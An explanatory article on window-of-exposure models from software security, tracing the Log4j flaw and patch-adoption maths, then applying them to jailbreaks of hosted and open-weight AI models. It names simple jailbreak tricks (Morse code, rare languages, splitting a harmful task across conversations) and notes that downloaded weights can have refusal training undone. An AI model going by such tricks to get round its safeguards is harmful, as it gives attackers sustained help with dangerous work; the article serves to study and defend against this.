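# Window-of-exposure models: patch speed, exploitation, and the difference between hosted and open-weight AI models

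## Basic terms of vulnerabilities, patches and jailbreaks

Window-of-exposure models are simple mathematical models from computer security that estimate how much harm a software flaw can do, based on how long attackers can exploit it and how many systems lack the fix during that time. Security researchers have used them since about 2000. The same reasoning applies to AI models, because people keep finding ways around the safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from, for example, helping someone build a weapon. Each field has its own terms, and the history of one famous flaw illustrates most of those used for ordinary software.

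### One flaw, from the code to the last unpatched server

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that lets someone break the rules a system should enforce, for example by running their own programs on somebody else's server. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States, lists design decisions, configuration and changes in a system's surroundings as causes, in addition to programming mistakes.

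The Log4j flaw began as a design decision. Log4j is a free software library that keeps a log, or record, of what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. In July 2013 a member of the open-source community submitted code for a new feature that let Log4j look up data on other servers while writing a log entry, and the volunteers reviewed and accepted it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, the feature had no protection against servers controlled by an attacker. Programs often log text that strangers send them, such as a mistyped username. If that text contained a lookup instruction pointing to the attacker's server, Log4j would fetch code from there and run it.

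Nobody reported this to the project for more than eight years. On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business emailed the foundation a description of the flaw, a pointer to the faulty code and a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that an attack works. In the terms of CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the engineer was both the finder and the reporter. The foundation was the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product, even if they give it away.

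Disclosure is when the public learns of a flaw, although CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* points out that some formal life-cycle models use the word for the earlier, private report to the vendor. In coordinated disclosure, the finder, the vendor and sometimes an intermediary share what they know before telling everyone else, so that a fix can be ready when the flaw is made public.

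This nearly worked with Log4j. The foundation thought secrecy was impractical because so many people used the library, so its volunteers discussed and wrote the fix in the open. They added it to the public code on 5 December and marked a near-final version for testing the next day, without a security warning. On 9 December, a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted about the flaw on WeChat with a partly redacted screenshot of a working attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered it a reasonable hypothesis that BoundaryX or someone close to it had worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not verify this. It would not be unusual, since anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor changed, and so a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs.

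The foundation then brought its release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December, sixteen days after the engineer's email. This release was the patch, a changed version of the software that should remove the flaw. Researchers then examined Log4j closely and found more flaws, and the foundation released three further versions by the end of the year.

An exploit is a tool or technique that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A technology company saw the earliest known use of one against Log4j over two days from 1 December, and judged that it looked like tests of the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed classified and unclassified material and found no other use before 9 December. One company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable systems within two hours of publication, and five days after disclosure the internet company Cloudflare was counting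 400 attempts per second. Some of this activity came from researchers, whose scanning was hard to distinguish from that of attackers. The Board was somewhat surprised to find that exploitation stayed below what many experts had predicted. It had only anecdotal evidence for this, because many organisations do not record such attacks and few have to report them.

Attackers have good reason to keep their exploits secret, so the date on which an exploit first existed is usually a guess. CERT/CC therefore tracks when someone publishes a working exploit and when someone observes an attack, either of which can happen without the other.

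A patch protects a system only once somebody installs it. CERT/CC calls this person the deployer, and in most organisations it is a system administrator. Patching Log4j was difficult because no list existed of who used the library, and many administrators did not know which of their products contained it. Installing the new version could also disrupt systems that depended on the library. One US cabinet department reported 33,000 hours of work on its own networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer".

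### Zero-day and n-day

The terms "zero-day" and "n-day" describe when an attack happens relative to the patch. Anyone who broke into a server through Log4j on 9 December 2021 was exploiting a zero-day, because the vendor had not yet released a fix. On 19 January 2022 the security company Sophos saw a wave of attacks begin against servers running VMware Horizon, a remote-desktop product that includes Log4j. The patch had been out for 40 days by then, so the attackers depended on machines that still ran the old code. The same flaw was now an n-day, where n is the number of days since the fix came out.

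Sources define zero-day differently, which affects whether the Log4j attacks of 9 December count. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, applies the term to attacks on a "previously unknown" vulnerability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise define it as a flaw unknown to the provider, which has had "zero days" to repair it. The attacks hardly qualify under these definitions, since the Apache Software Foundation had known about the flaw for fifteen days. Red Hat's *Explaining Security Lingo* instead defines a zero-day by the absence of a patch. This definition suits window models better, because they add up the time servers spend with no fix to install, whether or not the vendor privately knows about the flaw.

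### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

A language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A model that can explain virology to a student can also explain some of it to someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Developers therefore add safeguards in two places to stop the model from helping with harmful requests.

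Refusal training changes a model's weights. People rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated well, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also collect prompts that have fooled the model and train it on those. Bengio and colleagues describe such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters". A copy of the weights therefore includes the refusal training, at least until someone alters it.

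The other safeguards are separate from the weights and work only where someone runs them. The most important is the classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, here text to block and text to allow. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built classifiers for its model Claude Opus 4, at first only for biological weapons. Staff listed which uses to prohibit, which to permit, and which could be legitimate but were close to dangerous ones. They used this list to generate artificial prompts and answers of each kind, then trained other language models to tell them apart. These classifiers check both the user's messages and the model's answers in real time and can block either.

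Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set them to allow only requests that looked very clearly safe, knowingly blocking some that were probably harmless. To users, the model appears to turn down reasonable questions.

In addition to running real-time classifiers, a provider can keep logs of conversations, within its privacy rules, and analyze them afterwards with programs that need more computation. Anthropic reports that these offline monitors perform better than the real-time classifiers, because no user is waiting for an answer, but they cannot intervene immediately. A provider can also cut off a user who misuses the model, or exempt a vetted laboratory from some of the blocking.

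### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give examples that need no technical skill. A user can write the request in Morse code or in a language that is rare in the training data, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

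The jailbreaks that worry developers most are universal ones, which work on most harmful questions in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work with several leading AI companies, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information, as opposed to a single toxic reply. The experts whom Anthropic consulted on biological and similar weapons expected a model to help an attacker most over a long project with many steps and many ways to fail. A jailbreak that keeps working for weeks could therefore help far more than a single leaked fact, which adds little to what a library offers.

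In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its testers ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and worked out the cost of finding such a jailbreak for each. An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost $58 to find. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that a search by the same method would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools with little effort or skill, and an expert could probably find more jailbreaks.

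Even the stronger result does not guarantee that a model will resist every jailbreak. Anthropic's own testers had also found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but the company wrote that someone would probably find one eventually, and that it suspected no provider could build a perfectly resistant model today. If Anthropic is right, what happens after a jailbreak is found matters as much as how hard it was to find.

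A jailbreak is closest to what ordinary software security calls an exploit. The vulnerability is the gap in the safeguards that the jailbreak uses, and the nearest thing to a patch is a retrained classifier or model. A jailbreak's severity depends partly on what attackers can do without it. Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4j flaw in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak with the same result today would get the lowest rating, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

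### Hosted and open-weight models

Ordinary software reaches its users in two ways, which CERT/CC treats differently. A vendor may ship copies that customers install, as with Log4j, and each customer then has to hear about a fix and apply it. Or the vendor may run the software on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet. The vendor is then also the deployer, and can deploy a fix as soon as it is ready, without telling anyone.

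The same distinction applies to AI models. A hosted model runs on servers that the provider controls, and users send it text and receive text back through an app or a programming interface (API). *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes what happens in between as a hidden procedure that may include one or more language models and steps before and after them. Classifiers run in those steps. The provider can change any part of the procedure. Some providers let customers train a version for their own needs, but that version normally stays on the provider's servers.

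An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers publish the weights but keep the training data and training code private. Whoever downloads the weights runs their own copy, so they can leave out the classifiers, keep no logs, and undo the refusals with some further training. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one or make anyone switch, as Bengio and colleagues note.

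Whoever holds a copy of a model controls its outside safeguards, whatever the developer intended. A company that offers an open-weight model on its own servers hosts that copy and can put classifiers around it, but its customers can still download the weights and run the model without those classifiers. If thieves stole the weights of a hosted model, they could run it without any outside safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

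The Log4j attack of 2021 still works on servers that nobody has updated. A provider can stop a jailbreak of a hosted model for every user at once by changing its system, but a jailbreak of a downloaded model can keep working for as long as anyone keeps the file. Each attack starts working at one point and stops at another, perhaps years later. What determines how much harm it does in between, and who can change that?

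## What the window of exposure is and how the life-cycle models divide it

### Schneier's danger curve

In 2000, security experts were arguing about whether researchers should publish the flaws they find. Supporters of publication, or "full disclosure", believed that it forced vendors to write patches, and opponents believed that it armed attackers. Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, a newsletter on computer security, pointed out that both sides wanted the same thing, which was to keep what he called the window of exposure as small as possible. The window lasts until the vendor has issued a patch and the people who run the affected systems have installed it. Schneier described five phases:

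1. The flaw exists, but nobody has discovered it, so nobody can exploit it.
2. Someone has discovered the flaw but not announced it. A few people may know how to attack, and nobody knows to defend. Schneier thought this could be an enormous risk or none at all, depending on who those people were.
3. Someone announces the flaw. More people learn about it and the risk rises.
4. Someone publishes an automatic attack tool, and the number of people who can exploit the flaw shoots up.
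5. The vendor issues a patch, and the risk shrinks as people install it. Some never do, so part of the risk remains until they replace their old systems.

Real flaws can skip phases. If the vendor is quick enough, phases 3 and 4 may never happen, and if the vendor doesn't care or no fix is possible, phase 5 never happens.

A year later a Microsoft manager, Scott Culp, called the publication of flaws "information anarchy". Schneier (2001) replied in *Crypto-Gram*, restating the idea as a graph. It plots danger against time, and the window of exposure is the area under the line. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw and rises each time the news spreads further. It rises most sharply when an attack tool appears, because people with no skill can use the tool and anyone can copy it for free. Schneier thought this raised the danger "by orders of magnitude". The patch then reduces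 the danger, but never to zero. He didn't blame system administrators for the remaining danger, because they had too many patches to install and many of the patches were badly made.

The graph shows two ways to shrink the window. Keeping flaws secret lowers the line, because fewer people can attack, and patching quickly makes the line fall sooner. Schneier doubted that either would work reliably, because secrecy was impossible to enforce across the internet and patches often went uninstalled. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card numbers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server that the company had patched a year and a half earlier. He concluded that, for the most part, no central authority controls the size and shape of the window. Schneier, whose company sold network monitoring, recommended monitoring networks for attacks in progress, whichever flaw the attacker uses.

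### Equal windows, unequal areas

Two imaginary flaws, each affecting 1,000 servers, show how windows of the same length can differ in area. Someone discovers each flaw on day 0 and the last owner installs the patch on day 100, so both windows are 100 days long. The vendor has no patch for flaw A until day 100, and every owner installs it that day. The patch for flaw B comes out on day 10, when 900 of the owners install it immediately and the other 100 wait until day 100.

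The simplest way to measure the area is to count the systems that lack the fix each day and add up the counts, which gives the exposure in system-days. Flaw A produces 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 system-days. Flaw B produces 900 × 10 + 100 × 100 = 19,000, less than a fifth as many.

Schneier's version also depends on how dangerous each day is. Suppose an attack tool makes every system-day 100 times as dangerous, and it appears on day 95 for flaw A but on day 5 for flaw B. Flaw A accumulates 95,000 units of danger before the tool appears and 500,000 in the five days after. Flaw B accumulates 5,000 before the tool appears, 500,000 between day 5 and day 10, and then another 900,000 from the 100 slow owners.

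| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of window | 100 days | 100 days |
| Owners install the patch | all on day 100 | 900 on day 10, 100 on day 100 |
| Exposure | 100,000 system-days | 19,000 system-days |
| Attack tool appears | day 95 | day 5 |
| Exposure weighted by danger | 595,000 | 1,405,000 |

Flaw B now looks more than twice as bad as flaw A, and nearly two thirds of its danger comes from the tenth of owners who patched late. But nobody knows the right weighting factor. The factor of 100 used here is arbitrary, and Schneier did not define a unit for danger.

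System-days are easier to count, but a day when only one researcher knows about the flaw is weighted the same as a day when anyone can download a tool to exploit it.

### What the records of break-ins showed

Schneier offered no measurements for his curve. Three months after his first essay, *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) compared a similar curve with break-in reports that CERT/CC had collected from 1996 to 1999.

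Their model has seven events. The first three are birth, discovery and disclosure, which always come in that order. Birth is when someone first deploys the faulty product, and disclosure is when the discoverer tells a wider audience, which may be a public mailing list or only the vendor. The next three can come in any order. In correction, the vendor releases a fix. In publicity, news of the flaw spreads out of control. In scripting, someone automates the attack or writes a recipe that a novice can follow. The last event is death, when almost no exploitable systems remain or attackers lose interest.

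The model also puts each computer in one of three states. A computer is hardened if it has every security patch, vulnerable if it lacks at least one, and compromised once an attacker has broken in. Most computers go back and forth between hardened and vulnerable as new flaws appear and administrators patch them.

For their case studies, Arbaugh and colleagues picked the three flaws with the most incidents in the CERT/CC records. They read the summary of each incident and counted only clear cases of a successful break-in.

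The first flaw was in phf, a small directory program that came with two popular web servers. Its programmers forgot to filter out the line-break character, so an attacker could add commands to a web request and the server would run them. Jennifer Myers posted details of the flaw on the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 February 1996, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. Break-ins did not rise significantly until August, after someone released an attack script in June.

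The second case combines two flaws in a mail server from the University of Washington that used the IMAP protocol. Both were buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more text than it has set aside memory for, and the excess can overwrite other memory. The records rarely showed which flaw an attacker had used, but the monthly chart has two humps, one for each. Some attackers scanned several million addresses for vulnerable servers.

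The third flaw, also a buffer overflow, was in BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Attackers used it successfully for a much shorter time, perhaps because administrators look after the central machines that run it more carefully.

The published charts show monthly figures without totals, so the totals below are estimates, after 30 months for phf and IMAP and six months for BIND. They come from a curve that Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues fitted to the same records in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (2000). They found that the running total grew roughly with the square root of time.

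| Flaw | Disclosed | Attack script | Break-ins continued for | Reported break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phf | 5 February 1996 | June 1996 | over two and a half years | about 900 |
| IMAP | 2 March 1997; 10 July 1998 | 1 May 1997; 16 July 1998 | a year or more | about 500 |
| BIND | 8 April 1998 | almost two months later | about six months | about 100 |

Browne and colleagues had expected something like Schneier's curve, with break-ins building up gradually and falling once a patch was available, but they wrote that they "were wrong". Reports jumped soon after the script appeared and then declined slowly. In all three cases, a patch had been available for at least a month before sites reported break-ins. Schneier had put the attack tool before the patch, but here the worst period came after the patch. Installing patches sooner could therefore have prevented almost all of the reported break-ins,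 while releasing them sooner would have prevented little.

Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that scripts, more than disclosure, drove the attacks. The best evidence is that the phf flaw let an attacker run any command, but most of the reported attackers only copied the password file, which was all the script did. They were probably running a tool they did not understand. The timing is weaker evidence, because sites chose whether to report and may have stopped once a flaw was well known. The sample contains only the three most exploited flaws, so it cannot show how many scripts attackers ignored. Disclosure may also matter indirectly, since the scripts came after it.

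### Later models

Schneier's "danger" combines the number of vulnerable machines and the rate of break-ins, which Rescorla drew as separate curves in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*. The rate of break-ins depends on both the number of vulnerable machines and how interested attackers are in exploiting them. Break-ins may fall because administrators have patched or because attackers have moved on to something newer, and Rescorla did not know how much each contributes.

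Rescorla's life cycle also splits exploitation into a private stage, when only the discoverer and a few associates can attack, and a public one. If a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first and the vendor announces it together with a fix, there is no private stage. If an attacker finds it first, the private stage lasts until somebody notices. Some observers put this at about a month on average, though Rescorla found no good data. He treated the cost of break-ins as related to the area under the curve of break-ins over time, but not determined by it, because some machines are worth far more than others. He used these distinctions to ask whether looking for flaws does any good.

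Others wanted to compare vendors. A common measure, "days of risk", began when a flaw became public. Kymberlee Price and Kouns (2015), in *Stranger Danger! What is the Risk from 3rd Party Libraries?*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, objected that a vendor may have known about the flaw for months by then. They proposed the Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics framework, or VTEM. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, list its nine dates:

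- the flaw enters the product
- someone discovers it
- someone informs the vendor
- the vendor acknowledges the report
- the vendor releases a solution
- the flaw becomes public
- a third party offers a solution
- someone publishes an exploit
- the customer puts the solution in place

Each interval is the time between two dates. Vendor response time runs from the report to the acknowledgement, and time to patch from the report to the solution. Total time to patch starts earlier, at discovery. A customer's time of exposure runs from the release of the solution to its installation, so it is much narrower than Schneier's window. According to *BHUSA15* (2015), an attendee's notes on the talk, one of the speakers' examples was a vendor that wrote a patch but saved it for its next version, leaving its customers exposed for 451 days.

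The framework is hard to apply because vendors seldom publish the dates it uses. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked at 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found no published date for when any of them was reported to the vendor. They also added a date for the first attack, since VTEM has one only for the first published exploit.

CERT/CC's model instead focuses on the order of six events: vendor aware, fix ready, fix deployed, public aware, exploit public and attacks observed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vultron Update* (2023) attributes the model to a 2021 report by Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring. Six events can be arranged in 720 orders, but only 120 are possible here because a vendor must know about a flaw before it can prepare a fix, and the fix must be ready before anyone can deploy it. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* reduces these to 70 by assuming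 that the vendor learns about the flaw no later than just after the public does, and that a published exploit immediately alerts the public.

In the best order, the vendor learns of the flaw, prepares a fix and deploys it before the public learns of the flaw, and attacks come last. The worst order starts with attacks and ends with the deployed fix. If chance alone decided each next step, the worst order would occur about once in twelve cases and the best about once in 400. Log4j fell between the two. The vendor knew first, but the first apparent tests of an attack came before the fix was ready, and the public found out before most users could install it.

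CERT/CC lists "fix ready" and "fix deployed" separately from "public aware" so that the model also covers vendors that run their own software and can deploy a fix quietly.

The order of events alone does not give the size of the window of exposure. CERT/CC's *Limitations and Future Work* acknowledges that the model does not account for how much time passes between events, so a fix ready a week before the first attack counts the same as one ready three months before. The model also treats deployment as a single moment, although a fix spreads from system to system. An organisation with 1,000 vulnerable servers might call a fix deployed once 80% of them have it, which would leave 200 open to attack.

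### Five intervals that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion arises because people say "patch" both when a vendor writes a fix and when an administrator installs it. To keep the intervals apart, suppose a researcher discovers a flaw on day 0 and tells the vendor on day 10. The vendor releases a patch and announces the flaw on day 40, and the first known attack anywhere happens on day 55. Attackers break into one particular company on day 70. The company installs the patch on day 100 and finds the intruder on day 210.

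| Interval | Start | End | Length here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of exposure (this company) | discovery | company installs the patch | 100 days |
| Time to exploit | disclosure | first known attack | 15 days |
| Time to patch | report to vendor | patch release | 30 days |
| Time unpatched | earliest evidence that anyone knew | patch release | 40 days |
| Dwell time | break-in at the company | company finds the intruder | 140 days |

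Time to patch measures how quickly the vendor releases a patch, not how quickly the company installs it. Time unpatched, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy define it, describes the product and also ends at the release, even though this company's servers went without the patch for another 60 days.

Time to exploit depends heavily on where the count begins. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy count from the earliest evidence that anyone knew of the flaw, which would give 55 days here. Their term for the 15-day interval is "disclosure to exploit". Two reports can therefore give very different figures for the same flaw and both be correct.

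Dwell time is a property of the break-in, and its closest equivalent in these models is the time a computer spends in Arbaugh and colleagues' compromised state. Installing the patch on day 100 kept new attackers out but did not remove the one already inside, who stayed for another 110 days.

### Three hard cases

Suppose attackers had begun using the flaw on day 5, before the vendor knew about it. Time to patch would still be 30 days, but time to exploit, counted from disclosure, would be minus 35. Averaging such figures is misleading, since a flaw at minus 35 and another at plus 35 average to zero. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report the negative and positive values separately. The start of the window is also hard to date, because attackers don't announce their discoveries. Arbaugh and colleagues heard rumours that people had known about the BIND flaw for months before its disclosure,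 but could not confirm them. Rescorla expected attackers with a private exploit to choose more valuable targets, so even a low rate of early attacks can do serious damage.

If the company never installs the patch, time to patch and time unpatched stay at 30 and 40 days, but the window remains open until the company retires the server. A few forgotten machines can then account for most of the total. Ten servers left unpatched for ten years add up to 36,500 system-days, compared with 30,000 for 1,000 servers that each wait 30 days. Those ten may not be in as much danger, since attackers may have lost interest, though sometimes only temporarily. None of CERT/CC's 70 orders can represent this case, because each includes a deployed fix. If the vendor never releases a patch, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy count the interval up to the day of the calculation and mark it as ongoing. Leaving such flaws out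 would remove some of the worst ones from the average.

Some flaws do no known harm. Schneier described one in PGP, a program for encrypting email, in the same newsletter as his five phases. An attacker could alter someone's public key so that both of them could read messages sent to that person. The vendor checked all 1.2 million keys on its server and found no sign of tampering, although this did not cover keys exchanged in other ways. Counting system-days would give this flaw a large exposure, while Rescorla's curve of break-ins would stay at zero. Its time to exploit is undefined. Entering zero would group it with flaws that attackers used on the day of disclosure, and leaving it out would limit the average to flaws that attackers are known to have used.

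## Calculating exposure from exploit, patch and adoption times

A first estimate of a flaw's exposure needs only three numbers: the day x when attackers have a working exploit, the day p when the vendor releases a fix, and the adoption rate β, which is the share of still-unpatched systems that install the fix per day. Both x and p are counted from the same starting point.

### The simplest model

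If β is 1/144, about 0.7% of the unpatched systems install the fix each day. With 1,000 unpatched servers, that is about seven on the first day, and with 500 left, it is three or four a day. This is exponential decay, so the share of systems still unpatched t days after the release is exp(−βt). The average time to install the fix is 1/β days, here 144, and half of the systems have it after about 100 days.

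The exposure is the total of system-days from x onwards. Dividing it by the number of systems gives the exposure per system, in days.

If the exploit comes before the patch, every system is open to attack for p − x days, because no fix exists. After the release, the unpatched share decays from 1 towards 0, and the area under that curve is 1/β, the average time a system takes to adopt the patch. The total exposure is (p − x) + 1/β.

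If the fix comes before the exploit, some owners have already installed it when the exploit appears. The share who have not is exp(−β(x − p)). They take another 1/β days on average, because in this model the time an owner has already waited does not affect how much longer they will take. The average exposure across all owners is therefore (1/β) × exp(−β(x − p)) days.

One formula covers both cases, where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets:

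Exposure per system = max(p − x, 0) + (1/β) × exp(−β × max(x − p, 0))

The first term is the time when no fix exists for owners to install. The second is the time when a fix exists but owners have not installed it. The table gives the result for four adoption speeds.

| Adoption | Exploit 5 days after the fix | Exploit 7 days before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 days | 7 days |
| Mean delay of 10 days | 6 days | 17 days |
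| Mean delay of 144 days | 139 days | 151 days |
| None, counted until a year after the fix | 360 days | 372 days |

When owners take 144 days on average to adopt the patch, exposure depends little on whether the attackers or the vendor finished first. The 12-day difference between the two columns adds only 9%. When adoption is immediate, the same difference raises exposure from zero to a week.

If the exploit came before the fix, releasing the fix a day sooner removes one day of exposure per system, and so does cutting the mean adoption delay by a day. But in the slow case, faster release can remove at most seven days of exposure per system, while faster adoption can remove up to 144.

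Anyone studying many flaws has to apply the formula to each flaw before averaging, because early and late exploits cancel out if their times are averaged first. With immediate adoption, a flaw exploited 30 days before its fix has 30 days of exposure, and one exploited 30 days after its fix has none, so the average exposure is 15 days. The average gap between exploit and fix is zero, and putting that into the formula would give no exposure.

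### Immediate adoption and no adoption

If every system gets the fix on the day it is released, the second term disappears and the exposure is max(p − x, 0). A fix released two days after the exploit leaves two days of exposure, and one released before the exploit leaves none. A vendor that runs its own software comes closest to this case. Its exposure depends on the time between x and p, including any days when attackers had the exploit and the vendor did not yet know.

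If nobody installs the fix, β is zero and the exposure grows without limit. It then makes sense to count only up to some horizon T. For an exploit that came first, the exposure up to T is

(p − x) + (1/β) × (1 − exp(−β(T − p)))

As β approaches zero, exposure approaches T − x. The release date p drops out because almost nobody installs the fix. An exploit that appears on day 10 then gives 355 days of exposure by the end of the first year and 1,815 by the end of the fifth. Copies of an AI model's published weights can stay exposed in this way if their holders ignore a safer version.

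Real populations often include both owners who eventually install a fix and owners who never do. Suppose an exploit and a fix appear on the same day, 95% of owners install the fix with a mean delay of 10 days, and 5% never install it. Over five years, the first group contributes 9.5 days to the average exposure and the second contributes 91. The 5% who never install the fix account for about nine tenths of the total, so faster patching by everyone else could reduce the average by at most 9.5 days.

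### Lohn and Jackson's model

Nobody knows x or p before a flaw becomes public, so *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) replaces the fixed dates with probability curves fitted to past data. Lohn and Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted to know whether AI that speeds up each step would help attackers or defenders more. They count time from the day of disclosure and include only flaws that had no patch by then, about 22% of the total.

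For patch writing they used a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for waiting times in which the daily chance of an event can rise or fall with time. The share of flaws with a patch by day t is

1 − exp(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

The scale of 18.2 days is the time by which 63% of these flaws have a patch. Half have one within about 10 days, but the mean is about 29 days because a few take much longer. The shape of 0.57 is below 1, which means that the longer a flaw has gone without a patch, the less likely it is to get one on any given day. On this curve, that chance falls from about 11% on day 1 to 2.5% on day 30.

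Adoption follows the exponential curve of the simplest model, with a mean delay of 144 days.

For exploit writing they used a capped power law. The probability that an exploit exists by day t is

0.135 × t^0.349 × exp(−0.00079t)

The power of t grows more and more slowly, and the exponential factor lowers the result further because some flaws never get an exploit. This gives 24% by day 5, 50% by day 48 and 79% after a year. Lohn and Jackson left out the time attackers need to spread an exploit because they considered it too short to matter.

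A system is safe once the vendor has written the patch and the owner has installed it, so the two delays add up. Finding the distribution of such a sum requires a convolution, which goes through every way of splitting the total between the two delays. The equation printed for this step, number 11 in the paper, contains a slip. It combines two cumulative curves, each giving the share finished by a certain day. Both approach 1, so their integral keeps growing, and it passes 1 before day 30, although no more than 100% of systems can have the patch. One of the two should be a density, which gives the probability of finishing at each particular moment:

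Share patched by day t = ∫ f(τ) × (1 − exp(−β(t − τ))) dτ, for τ from 0 to t

Here f(τ) is the density of the Weibull distribution. For each possible release day τ, the formula multiplies the probability that the vendor releases the patch that day by the share of owners who would install it in the time left. With this correction, the published parameters reproduce the published results, so the mistake seems to be in the printed equation, not the calculation.

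The last step is to multiply the share of unpatched systems by the probability that an exploit exists. The result peaks on day 55, when 78.5% of systems lack the patch and 52.3% of flaws have an exploit, so 41% of systems are exploitable. After a year, 10.7% of systems lack the patch and 79.3% of flaws have an exploit, so 8.5% of systems are exploitable.

These percentages are averages over many flaws. For any single flaw, no system is exploitable on day 55 unless an exploit exists by then, in which case every unpatched system is. In the model, the unpatched share ranges from 68%, if the vendor released the patch on the day of disclosure, to 100%, if there is still no patch.

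### Speeding up each step

Lohn and Jackson then changed one step at a time. The figures below come from rerunning their scenarios with the published parameters. The last column, which they did not report, is the area under each curve over one year, so it measures the same thing as the simple formula.

| Scenario | Peak | Exploitable on day 100 | Exposure per system in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
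| Baseline | 41% | 37% | 92 days |
| No delay in writing patches | 36% | 31% | 76 days |
| Adoption five times faster | 28% | 10% | 27 days |
| Instant exploits | 100% | 60% | 157 days |
| Instant exploits and instant patches | 100% | 50% | 133 days |
| Instant exploits, adoption five times faster | 100% | 15% | 58 days |

Making adoption five times faster removes about 70% of the first year's exposure. Eliminating the delay in writing patches is a more extreme change but removes only 17%. The reason, as in the simplest model, is that the mean delay is much longer for installing a patch (144 days) than for writing one (29 days).

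Flaws that already had a patch at disclosure have no patch-writing delay left to remove, so leaving them out makes patch writing look more important than it is. Averaged over all flaws, patch writing after disclosure takes only six or seven days.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), a brief for policymakers by the same two researchers, says that fivefold faster adoption would cut the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent". A number can't fall by more than 100%, so they must have meant roughly a fourfold reduction, from 37% to 10%. They also described the effect of faster patch writing as twenty times smaller, but this compares the 400% with an ordinary reduction of about 20%. Measured in the same way, faster adoption gives a 75% reduction and faster patch writing 17%, so adoption still has a much larger effect, between four and five times as large.

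Faster exploit writing increases exposure the most. With instant exploits, 60% of systems are still exploitable on day 100. If AI made both exploits and patches instant, attackers would still benefit overall, with 50% of systems exploitable on that day instead of 37%, because owners would still take time to install the patches. Instant exploits no longer look remote. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, and first ran code on a victim's system in under four hours.

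Owners often have good reasons to wait. Some cannot take their systems offline, and others fear that a patch will break something. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined fixes for more than 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects and estimated that about 5% introduced new errors and 7% did not fully repair the flaw. An incomplete fix typically took another half a year to correct. The model omits this delay because it assumes that every patch works. Lohn and Jackson therefore counted better ways of testing patches among the technologies that could speed up adoption. The model also omits the cost of these improvements, so it cannot show that faster adoption is the better use of a funder's money.

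### Where the inputs are weak

The exploit curve is the least reliable part of the calculation. It comes from *The Effect of Common Vulnerability Scoring System Metrics on Vulnerability Exploit Delay*, by Feutrill, Ranathunga and colleagues, which measured delays only for flaws listed in ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits. Lohn and Jackson found a similar shape in the records of a private exploit developer, but that developer also chose which flaws to work on. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* counted every catalogued flaw and found public exploit code for only 4.1% within a year, whereas the curve gives 79%. Using 4.1% would reduce the exploitable share after a year from 8.5% to 0.4%. The peak of 41% is therefore best read as an estimate for flaws that attract exploit writers, not for flaws in general.

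This matters less for the comparison between writing and adopting patches. On any given day both scenarios use the same exploit probability, so it cancels out in the ratio of their results. The ranking depends on the two patching delays.

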